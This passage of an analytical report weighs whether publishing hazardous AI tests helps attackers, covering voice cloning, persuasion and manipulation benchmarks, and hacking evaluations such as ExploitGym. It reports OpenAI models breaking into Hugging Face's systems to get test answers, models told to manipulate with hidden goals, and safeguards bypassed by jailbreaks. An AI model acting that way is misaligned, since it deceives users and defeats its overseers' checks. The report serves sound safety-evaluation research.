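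VALL-E 2's paper made less difference to F5-TTS, which doesn't predict codes one after another and so doesn't need Microsoft's method of avoiding loops. Other developers did adopt the method. *MARS6* (2025), which describes a small speech model, uses it with nearly the same settings. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) rebuilt it from the published description and applied it to Qwen3-TTS, an open model that often fails to repeat a word the right number of times. The method didn't help. With Microsoft's settings, the model got 5.7% of the highly repetitive items exactly right, compared with 7.9% without the method. Competitors could easily copy this part of VALL-E 2, but good cloning didn't depend on it.

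The Chinese company ByteDance may have delayed others for longer by holding back Seed-TTS. In June 2024, the system already scored above real recordings on the machine measure. More than a year later, *VoxCPM* (2025) reported the best overall results among open-source systems on ByteDance's test, but its English similarity score was 0.729, compared with 0.762 for Seed-TTS. Chen, Niu and colleagues note that ByteDance had not explained its model in detail and had trained it on several million hours of speech. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) attributes its gap behind Seed-TTS mainly to the amount and variety of training data. The lead could therefore have come from secrecy, data or both. It had gone by May 2026, when *PilotTTS* (2026) reported 0.815 in English and 0.862 in Chinese.

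ByteDance kept its model private but published the test, which contains 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese samples. Developers of rival systems have reported their similarity scores on it ever since. *GEPARD* (2026) used the English part to compare its model with six open-source cloning systems on identical inputs. *PilotTTS* presents its record similarity score as a main result and points out which competitors had not reported theirs. This is consistent with the argument for withholding tests, which is that a public score will direct research towards a hazardous target even if the system that first reached it stays private.

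*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) measured similarity with two speaker encoders and found that they often ranked the systems differently. When a system scores far above real recordings, the difference probably reflects a closer match to the sample clip more than any further gain in realism, as it did with VALL-E 2's listening scores.

### A release that never happened, and one Microsoft regretted

In March 2026 gentic.news' *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2* (2026), an article labelled "AI-Generated", wrongly reported that Microsoft had put the system's code and trained parameters on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Such a release would have reversed Microsoft's decision after less than two years. Microsoft's project page still describes VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, and its publication page offers demonstrations but no code. *Repetition, Not Length*, written six months after the supposed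 release, had to rebuild the sampling method because there was no code.

The article's details don't match the paper either. It gives VALL-E 2 a naturalness score of 4.2 against 4.3 for human speech, but Chen, Liu and colleagues used a comparative scale on which real speech is 0. It also gives a word error rate of 2.3% instead of 1.5%, and 60,000 hours of training data instead of 50,000. A reader who relied on the article would conclude that withholding had failed in a way it had not.

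Microsoft did release a different speech system, VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page records that the company published it on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September because people were using the tool in ways it had not intended. The page still links to the trained parameters of one version, and a copy of a larger one remains available as Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. After eleven days, Microsoft could no longer undo the release, much as with the face datasets. Withholding VALL-E 2 may have gained only a few months, but it at least let Microsoft choose when to act.

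By June 2026 Microsoft was itself selling voice cloning. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) describes a product that clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), a customer must apply for access and upload a recording in which the speaker consents. These checks can stop someone from using Microsoft's product to impersonate a stranger, but a criminal can still run one of the open systems at home.

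### What listeners can tell

Lavan and colleagues found in 2025 that voice clones could sound as real as recordings of people, and that listeners had difficulty telling the two apart. They did not find that clones sounded more human than real voices, although Miller and colleagues had found that White synthetic faces looked more human than real ones.

Microsoft's test of MAI-Voice-2 supports the same conclusion. Across 11 languages, listeners preferred the synthetic speech in 45.5% of 2,222 responses and the real recording in 44%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, they preferred the synthetic speech 50.8% of the time. If the responses were independent, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so this can't be distinguished from an even split. Microsoft sells the product, and its test measured preference rather than detection. Someone could recognise a synthetic voice and still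 prefer it because it is clearer.

In one respect, both kinds of test probably make cloned voices easier to detect than they are in a real fraud. Participants know that some of the voices are artificial and have nothing else to think about, while the target of a fraud expects a real call and may be frightened. In another respect, the tests make detection harder, because a relative who gets a fraudulent call knows how the supposed caller talks and can ask a question that only that person could answer.

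### Whether defenders used the time

A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. OpenAI's advice to stop using voices as passwords was the most practical suggestion in the three announcements, and it applied whether or not OpenAI released Voice Engine. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, many clones from freely available systems passed a strict voice check, which suggests that the advice was sound.

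The scores in the table help explain this. VALL-E 2's clones fell 0.136 short of real recordings on machine similarity, which left a verification system some room to set a threshold between them. VoxCPM's fell short by only 0.005. Once clones and real recordings score alike, no similarity threshold can separate them, and a bank has to depend on a detector for synthetic speech or on something other than the voice. The experiment can't show how many banks have made that change.

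Fraud statistics are even less help in judging what the delay achieved. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but that total includes emails, text messages and calls in the criminal's own voice. It doesn't separate out losses to cloned voices, and victims often can't know whether they heard one. Fraud also doesn't require the latest system. Shevlane and Dafoe described a case in 2020 in which criminals had faked a chief executive's voice, years before VALL-E. The trend in losses after October 2024 would therefore be poor evidence of whether F5-TTS had increased fraud or whether withholding VALL-E 2 had protected anyone.

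## Can harmful persuasion be measured apart from useful persuasion?

A large persuasive effect is harder to interpret than a high score for voice similarity, which has a fairly clear meaning whatever people do with the voice. Persuasion scores count honest and dishonest arguments alike. Unless researchers can measure harmful persuasion separately, any limit on persuasion will also restrict systems that help people stop smoking or encourage them to give to charity. With a separate measure, developers can limit harmful persuasion or reward only the useful kind.

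### Two cases that test the definition

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in AI systems, adds that manipulation is often covert.

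Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt at manipulation as a harm even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's reasoning. A successful attempt does further harm if the person then acts against their own interests. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with results, and bans subliminal techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Suppose a health agency's chatbot urges people to get a vaccine. Everything it tells them is true, but it doesn't mention that one person in ten has a day of fever afterwards. This has the open goal and sound reasons of rational persuasion, but *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) counts withholding information as manipulation if it undermines an informed decision. Whether it does so here depends on the listener. Most people would probably accept a day of fever, but someone with an exam the next morning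 might choose another date. Fact-checking wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the chatbot's statements are true in both.

Good reasoning doesn't fully protect the listener either. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) draws on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which one side chooses what information to reveal and the other reasons about it perfectly. Suppose a treatment helps 30% of patients, and patients accept it only if their own chance of benefit is at least 50%. Without more information, nobody accepts. A clinic offers a test that flags every patient the treatment would help and 3/7 of those it wouldn't, and it publishes both rates. The test flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of patients. A flagged patient's chance of benefit is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, so all of them accept. A perfectly accurate test would have persuaded only 30%. Half of those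 treated gain nothing, even though the clinic told no lies and the patients made no mistakes.

The definition is no easier to apply to a chatbot that answers every doubt with a dozen factual claims, some of them false. It offers evidence, as a rational persuader does, but faster than anyone could check it. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, and it is hard to know whether a model's factual errors are deliberate. Zaman and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only what a model produces. Under their approach, the false claims count against the chatbot whatever caused them, but the number of claims matters only if it undermines the listener's decision.

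### Why a flood of claims works

Chatbots seem to persuade people best when they make many factual claims. The main evidence is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

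Larger models and personalised messages made little difference, though many people had feared them most. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and giving it information about the listener added 0.4. Instructions mattered more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

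Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The successful method used the model described earlier that predicts changes in belief. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, the prediction model scored them all, and the participant saw only the best one. If h is the conversation so far, a₁ to a_k are the possible replies and R is the predicted effect, the system sent

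$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_k\}}R(h,a)$$

This is a mild use of a training signal, because the persuader's parameters did not change. A developer could also train the persuader with R as the reward, so that it would no longer have to generate a dozen replies each time.

If the predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The method therefore works best on a model whose replies vary a lot. It added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3 for open-weight models, but only 0.6 to a starting effect of 9.8 for commercial ones. The researchers suspect that the commercial models' replies were too alike to offer much choice. The small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

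The researchers also used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect (open-weight models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
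| Training on 9,000 successful conversations (open-weight models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a fact-focused model to make things up (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

In the last row, the extra false claims brought no extra persuasion, which offers some hope of separating honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it tries to make more claims. If so, a developer could remove many of the false claims without losing much persuasive effect. However, the experiment is not a strong test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

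Inaccuracy was worst when the researchers combined the most persuasive settings. Conversations then contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, so a listener heard six or seven false claims. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, about one of which was false.

Several of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the total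 number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Listeners hardly noticed the difference between true and false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. This is a problem for the definition of rational persuasion, which relies on the listener's scrutiny. If listeners who scrutinize claims accept false ones about as readily as true ones, their acceptance is poor evidence that the persuasion was rational.

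The same skill can serve good causes. In another of the team's experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and an AI that gave concrete facts about what donations achieve raised it by 21.3 pence. A rule that slowed chatbots to human speed would probably make their political persuasion less effective whether or not their claims were true.

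### Simulated listeners

Cheng and You avoided the expense of human participants by using a language model as the listener. They took claims from four existing collections of debates and persuasive arguments, had one model argue for each claim, and asked the listener to state its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuader's score was the change in the listener's position, so a move from 3 to 5 scored 2 points.

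They built this test to compare models, then used the same score as a reward in reinforcement learning. After training on about 2,700 items, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved its average gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38. That is close to the 0.44 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training, but far below the 1.27 of DeepSeek-R1. The trained model also did better against two listeners not used in training, improving from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with one and from 0.80 to as much as 0.87 with the other.

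Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, get more training out of each conversation. Their simulated listener has a hidden personality and a reason to resist. After each turn, the software asks it three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal, and reads off the probability it assigns to each answer. The average lead of "yes" over "no" is the listener's belief B, and the persuader's reward for turn t is half the change:

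$$B_t=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k}-p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}\right),\qquad r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}$$

A reply that raises B from −0.4 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.3. The persuader also gets a larger reward at the end if the listener agrees. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model tested. In another case of Goodhart's law, full agreement fell to 19.2% when the team rewarded only the changes in B, because the model learned to make listeners receptive without getting them to commit.

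Both projects show that a persuasion test with an automatic listener already has most of the parts of a training environment. They also weaken the case for withholding the prediction model, since anyone can download a language model and use it as a listener. How much they weaken it depends on whether the gains carry over to people, which neither project tested. Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts, and these reviewers mostly found the listener's changes of mind reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade the reviewers themselves. The prediction model, by contrast, did increase the persuasive effect on real participants.

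Neither reward penalised dishonesty or pressure. The model that Liu and colleagues trained still learned a method that a good counsellor might use. It began about 80% of conversations with open questions about the listener's concerns, and later proposed detailed plans. But its reward did not favour this method over a dishonest one, and when Wei and colleagues rewarded belief change alone, their models made up far more claims. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about whether the listener feels pressured, and lowering the reward if the answer is yes. If that worked, a single test environment could train models to persuade people without pressuring them.

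### Manipulative attempts and successful ones

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative attempts separately from their success, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a version that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then recorded whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

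An AI judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. But on public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. In finance, the manipulative version did better on one of the four measures, strengthening more people's existing beliefs, and in health it reversed more people's beliefs.

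Some tactics seemed to backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, while maligning other people correlated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they examined, so some of these may be due to chance.

A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of success. The study is weaker evidence that manipulation gains little over honest persuasion. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, so neither was a rational persuader by the researchers' definition, and the study compared more manipulation with less. The control cards were also one-sided. In the health task, they showed three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of the other, and they strengthened people's beliefs more often than the model did when told not to deceive. A fairer comparison would add an adviser who states the goal openly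 and admits the drawbacks.

A difference can also fail to reach significance because a study is too small. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Google's earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post for FAR.AI. Google had found no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet the average odds that a participant's opinion would flip had more than doubled, and the margins of error were too wide to show whether the increase was real.

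Results from one setting were also a poor guide to others. The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tested only British voters could badly misjudge how its model would affect Indian investors.

### Nine tests and seven winners

Studies with thousands of participants are slow, so many researchers use automated tests. If these all measured one skill, they would rank models in much the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine such tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one, the model encourages a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money, and in a third it has to trick another model into saying a secret word.

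To compare two rankings of n models, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. If d_i is the difference between model i's two positions, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, each model's rank differs by 1 between the tests, and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

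Excluding one of the nine tests, which gave unreliable results, the mean correlation between tests was only 0.25. Seven models took first place across the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The smallest models were weak on most of the tests. Among the five leading models the mean correlation was 0.00, so the choice of test could largely decide which of them looked most dangerous. Random error explains little of this, because each of the other eight tests gave consistent results.

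The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, at 0.56. The three tests of manipulation did not agree with those or with each other. With so few tests, this pattern could be due to chance, but Zaman and colleagues found something similar when they measured how often six models manipulated others in a range of tasks. Across five of the tasks, the mean correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. These results don't prove that manipulation and rational persuasion are separate skills, since a model can also rank low on a test because it refuses the task.

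### Skill and willingness

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. A model with strong safeguards could therefore look like a weak persuader. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused to play the secret-word game at all. Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

That correction misses indirect refusals. One of the tests asks a model to write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead. When it did argue for the false answer, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If w is the share of tasks that a model attempts and s is its success rate when it tries, then

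$$\text{score}\approx w\times s$$

provided that it never succeeds without trying. GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model with median skill that attempted 88% of the tasks, the highest rate in the study, would score 55%. The more skilful model would get the lower score, and anyone who got round its safeguards would have a much better persuader than the score suggested. Bowen and colleagues' proposal to test models both with and without safeguards would avoid this mistake.

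FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval measures only a model's willingness to persuade. It prompts the model to argue for positions ranging from the harmless, such as preferring cake to pie, to the plainly harmful, such as joining a terrorist group, and counts how often the model tries. It doesn't measure whether the arguments work, because nobody could ethically test the harmful ones on people. Kowal and colleagues reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always tried. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried 35% of the time.

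A low rate in one set-up doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, because small adjustments can change a model's willingness to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it had little time to reason and about 25% when it had more. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, still left the rate at 75%.

The FAR.AI test identifies harm by what the model argues for, which none of the accuracy checks do. An accurate case for joining a terrorist group would pass a fact-check and still be dangerous. The test is also safe to optimize for, since a company that reduces how often its model tries to persuade people on harmful topics makes the model harder to misuse. It can't replace a measure of how persuasive the model is, because safeguards can fail.

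### What a limit could apply to

The simplest limit would be a cap on total persuasive effect, but it would treat a charity appeal and a campaign of lies alike. It would also be unreliable if it depended on a single test, a weakness OpenAI's persuasion category also had before the company dropped it.

A ceiling on skill at manipulation is more promising. Evaluators would have to measure that skill without safeguards, on several tasks that match the harms they care about, and report refusals separately. Developers are best placed to do this because they can test a model before its final safety training, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. But a test that scores deception against a simulated listener, with refusals switched off, can also be used to train a model to deceive. Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish the results and the attempt rates but keep the simulated listener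 and the scoring code private.

Replacing the score is harder. An accuracy floor would exclude many of the conversations that relied on a flood of dubious claims, but the vaccine chatbot would pass it. One way to catch omissions would be to give participants the missing facts after the conversation and ask for their opinion again. If y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the average opinions before the conversation, after it and after the missing facts, the share of the change that survives is

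$$\frac{y_2-y_0}{y_1-y_0}$$

If opinion rises from 50 to 60 and then falls to 57 after people learn the missing facts, 70% of the change remains. People may give extra weight to whatever they heard last, so a second group would need to get all the facts at once. Someone would also have to decide which facts were missing. Doctors could probably agree on a list for a vaccine, but the two sides of an immigration debate would not.

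## Do public hacking tests help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that knowledge of a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software's maker can patch it. Public hacking tests are a harder case because developers may use them to train a model that can attack other software too, including software with flaws nobody has found yet. The evidence from 2026 suggests that access to the strongest models matters more than access to the tests.

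### What ExploitGym measured and released

In ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, the best-performing models were Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, and GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 120. Models had one two-hour attempt at each flaw and were not given the patch, which would have revealed the cause.

These totals leave out many attacks that worked. Obtaining the secret value proves that an attack has worked, and Mythos Preview did so on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. But an AI reviewer rejected attempts that used a different flaw from the one in the task. In a few cases the agent had decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. The strict count suits a software company that wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, but the looser count, which puts the two models nearly level, is a better guide to risk.

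Only Claude reviewed the Mythos Preview runs. On 58 attacks that human experts also judged, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an attack that used the wrong flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

The team then switched on the standard protections and repeated the tasks that each model had solved without them:

| | Flaws in the test | Mythos Preview, protections off | Mythos Preview, protections on | GPT-5.5, protections off | GPT-5.5, protections on |
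|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The protections seem to have stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's attacks and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. Their true effect may be a little smaller, since a second attempt at a difficult flaw can also fail by chance. This result is much more useful to defenders than to attackers, because it shows that older protections are still worth having but are no longer enough by themselves.

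When the team restored OpenAI's default filters on GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used a tool. But the team used ordinary prompts, and a determined attacker would try jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that its later model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so it might catch the attacker first.

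Scores have risen quickly since May. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI ran the whole test, the model exploited about 381 flaws. All the models in the original study exploited 239 between them, even though some runs lasted six hours. Newer models may well have scored higher than GPT-6 Astra.

Publishing the test gave attackers little they could use directly. The flaws came from public records and already had patches. The designers packaged every task so that others could run it, and Fortune (2026) described the benchmark as freely available, but complete solutions are not widely available. The team also removed details of known attacks from its descriptions of flaws in the Linux kernel. Attackers could still try the flaws on unpatched computers, but they could have done that before the test was published.

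Running such a test can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems to get answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident that month.

### Whether models learn the skill from tests

Publishing a hacking test could help attackers indirectly if developers train a model on it and attackers then use that model. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,504 requests for training and 5,000 for evaluation. Each request is in plain English, and the model must write the exact command that carries it out in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools. Some of these tools are for attacking systems and others are for investigating attacks, so the skill being tested is mildly hazardous.

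A program compares the model's command with the correct one and gives partial credit. To score the optional settings in a command, it uses a measure called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the model's settings that belong in the command, and R is the share of the correct settings that the model gives. If the correct command has three settings and the model gives two of them and nothing else, P is 1, R is 2/3 and the score is 0.8. The program never has to run the command, so training takes little compute.

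Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these requests by having it imitate correct commands and by using its score as the reward. Its average score rose by 7.5 percentage points, which made it about as good as a 685-billion-parameter model. This is direct evidence that training on a published test can improve a small model's use of hacking tools. But writing a correct command is much easier than turning a flaw into an attack, so the result may not carry over to exploits.

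ExploitGym would be a poor training signal for a weak model because it gives no partial credit. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, exploited only 4 of the 898 flaws. If a model succeeds on a flaw with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

If all the flaws were equally hard, this would be about 3.5% for GLM-5.1 and 79% for Mythos Preview. When all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward, so the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. An exploit test is therefore most useful for training to the companies that are already ahead, which could afford to build their own.

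Z.ai still improved very quickly. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find flaws by practising hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. This looks like good evidence that practice builds the skill, but it is weaker evidence against publishing tests, because a company can assemble practice tasks from the same public records used to build ExploitGym.

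Z.ai also gave a different account of where the ability came from. It titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), and "emergent" suggests that the hacking skill arose at least partly from better programming.

Anthropic makes that claim more strongly about Mythos Preview. According to the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from training in programming, reasoning and acting autonomously. Anthropic's report on the model also describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks compared with Claude Opus 4.6, as one would expect if general improvement explained the hacking scores.

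OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models. That is consistent with hacking skill being a by-product of general progress, though two companies could also have trained for it separately.

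If hacking skill is a by-product of programming skill, withholding hacking tests will do little to slow its development, because any company that builds a model good enough at programming will also get one that can hack. But outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic trained its model on. Newer models also aren't always better at hacking. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged a flaw unexploitable.

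Both accounts are probably partly true. General training seems to bring a model to the point where some of its attacks succeed, and practice can then reinforce those successes. Researchers could test this more cleanly by training two copies of one model on the same programming tasks, adding hacking tasks for only one, and comparing them on flaws neither had seen. Without such an experiment, it is hard to say how much of GLM-5.3's improvement came from practice.

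### How quickly the tests wear out

A hacking test is useful as a warning to defenders only while more capable models still score higher on it. Cybench, a public test, has 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the company's report. Cybench therefore can't show whether any later model is better at hacking.

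AISI uses longer tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that this version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

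These networks were small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, which had a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

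Zero Energy was new when AISI tested the models, so the models could not have trained on it. Their success therefore can't come from memorised answers, as a high score on an old public test might. It also shows that keeping a test private does not necessarily keep it difficult, because models can improve enough to pass a test they have never seen.

A perfect record on 12 runs doesn't show that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would still win all 12 about one time in 20. The success rate also doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators could keep using a saturated test for a while by reporting the cost of each success, which also matters to anyone planning an attack.

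Real companies may be harder to attack than Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits that AISI acknowledged. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to an attack in progress. One Windows security feature was off, the software lacked recent patches, and a mistake in the range's router gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Some of these differences could make a real network easier to attack, since attackers often get in through neglected systems.

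The lack of a human response may matter most, because it meant that Zero Energy required relatively little evasion of detection, the skill that had improved least. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model, and failed to attack fully hardened targets.

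Public tests built from old flaws can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, evaluators who want an accurate score have to keep adding recent flaws. Recent flaws are also the most useful to attackers, because fewer people have installed the patches. The case for withholding a test made from last month's flaws is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding ExploitGym.

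### What restricted access gained

Anthropic tried to help defenders by controlling who could use Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave trusted organisations access to it through Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others. Anthropic funded $100 million of usage and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before a similar model became widely available.

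According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), members of the Glasswing programme found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is the number found, not the number repaired, and some reported flaws turn out to be unimportant. In the original CyberGym study, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed, previously unknown flaws, according to noze. Crashes and flaws are different things, so these figures don't imply a similar rate for Glasswing.

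The head start lasted about five months. The news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's release by two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate it, then let anyone download it under a permissive licence. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

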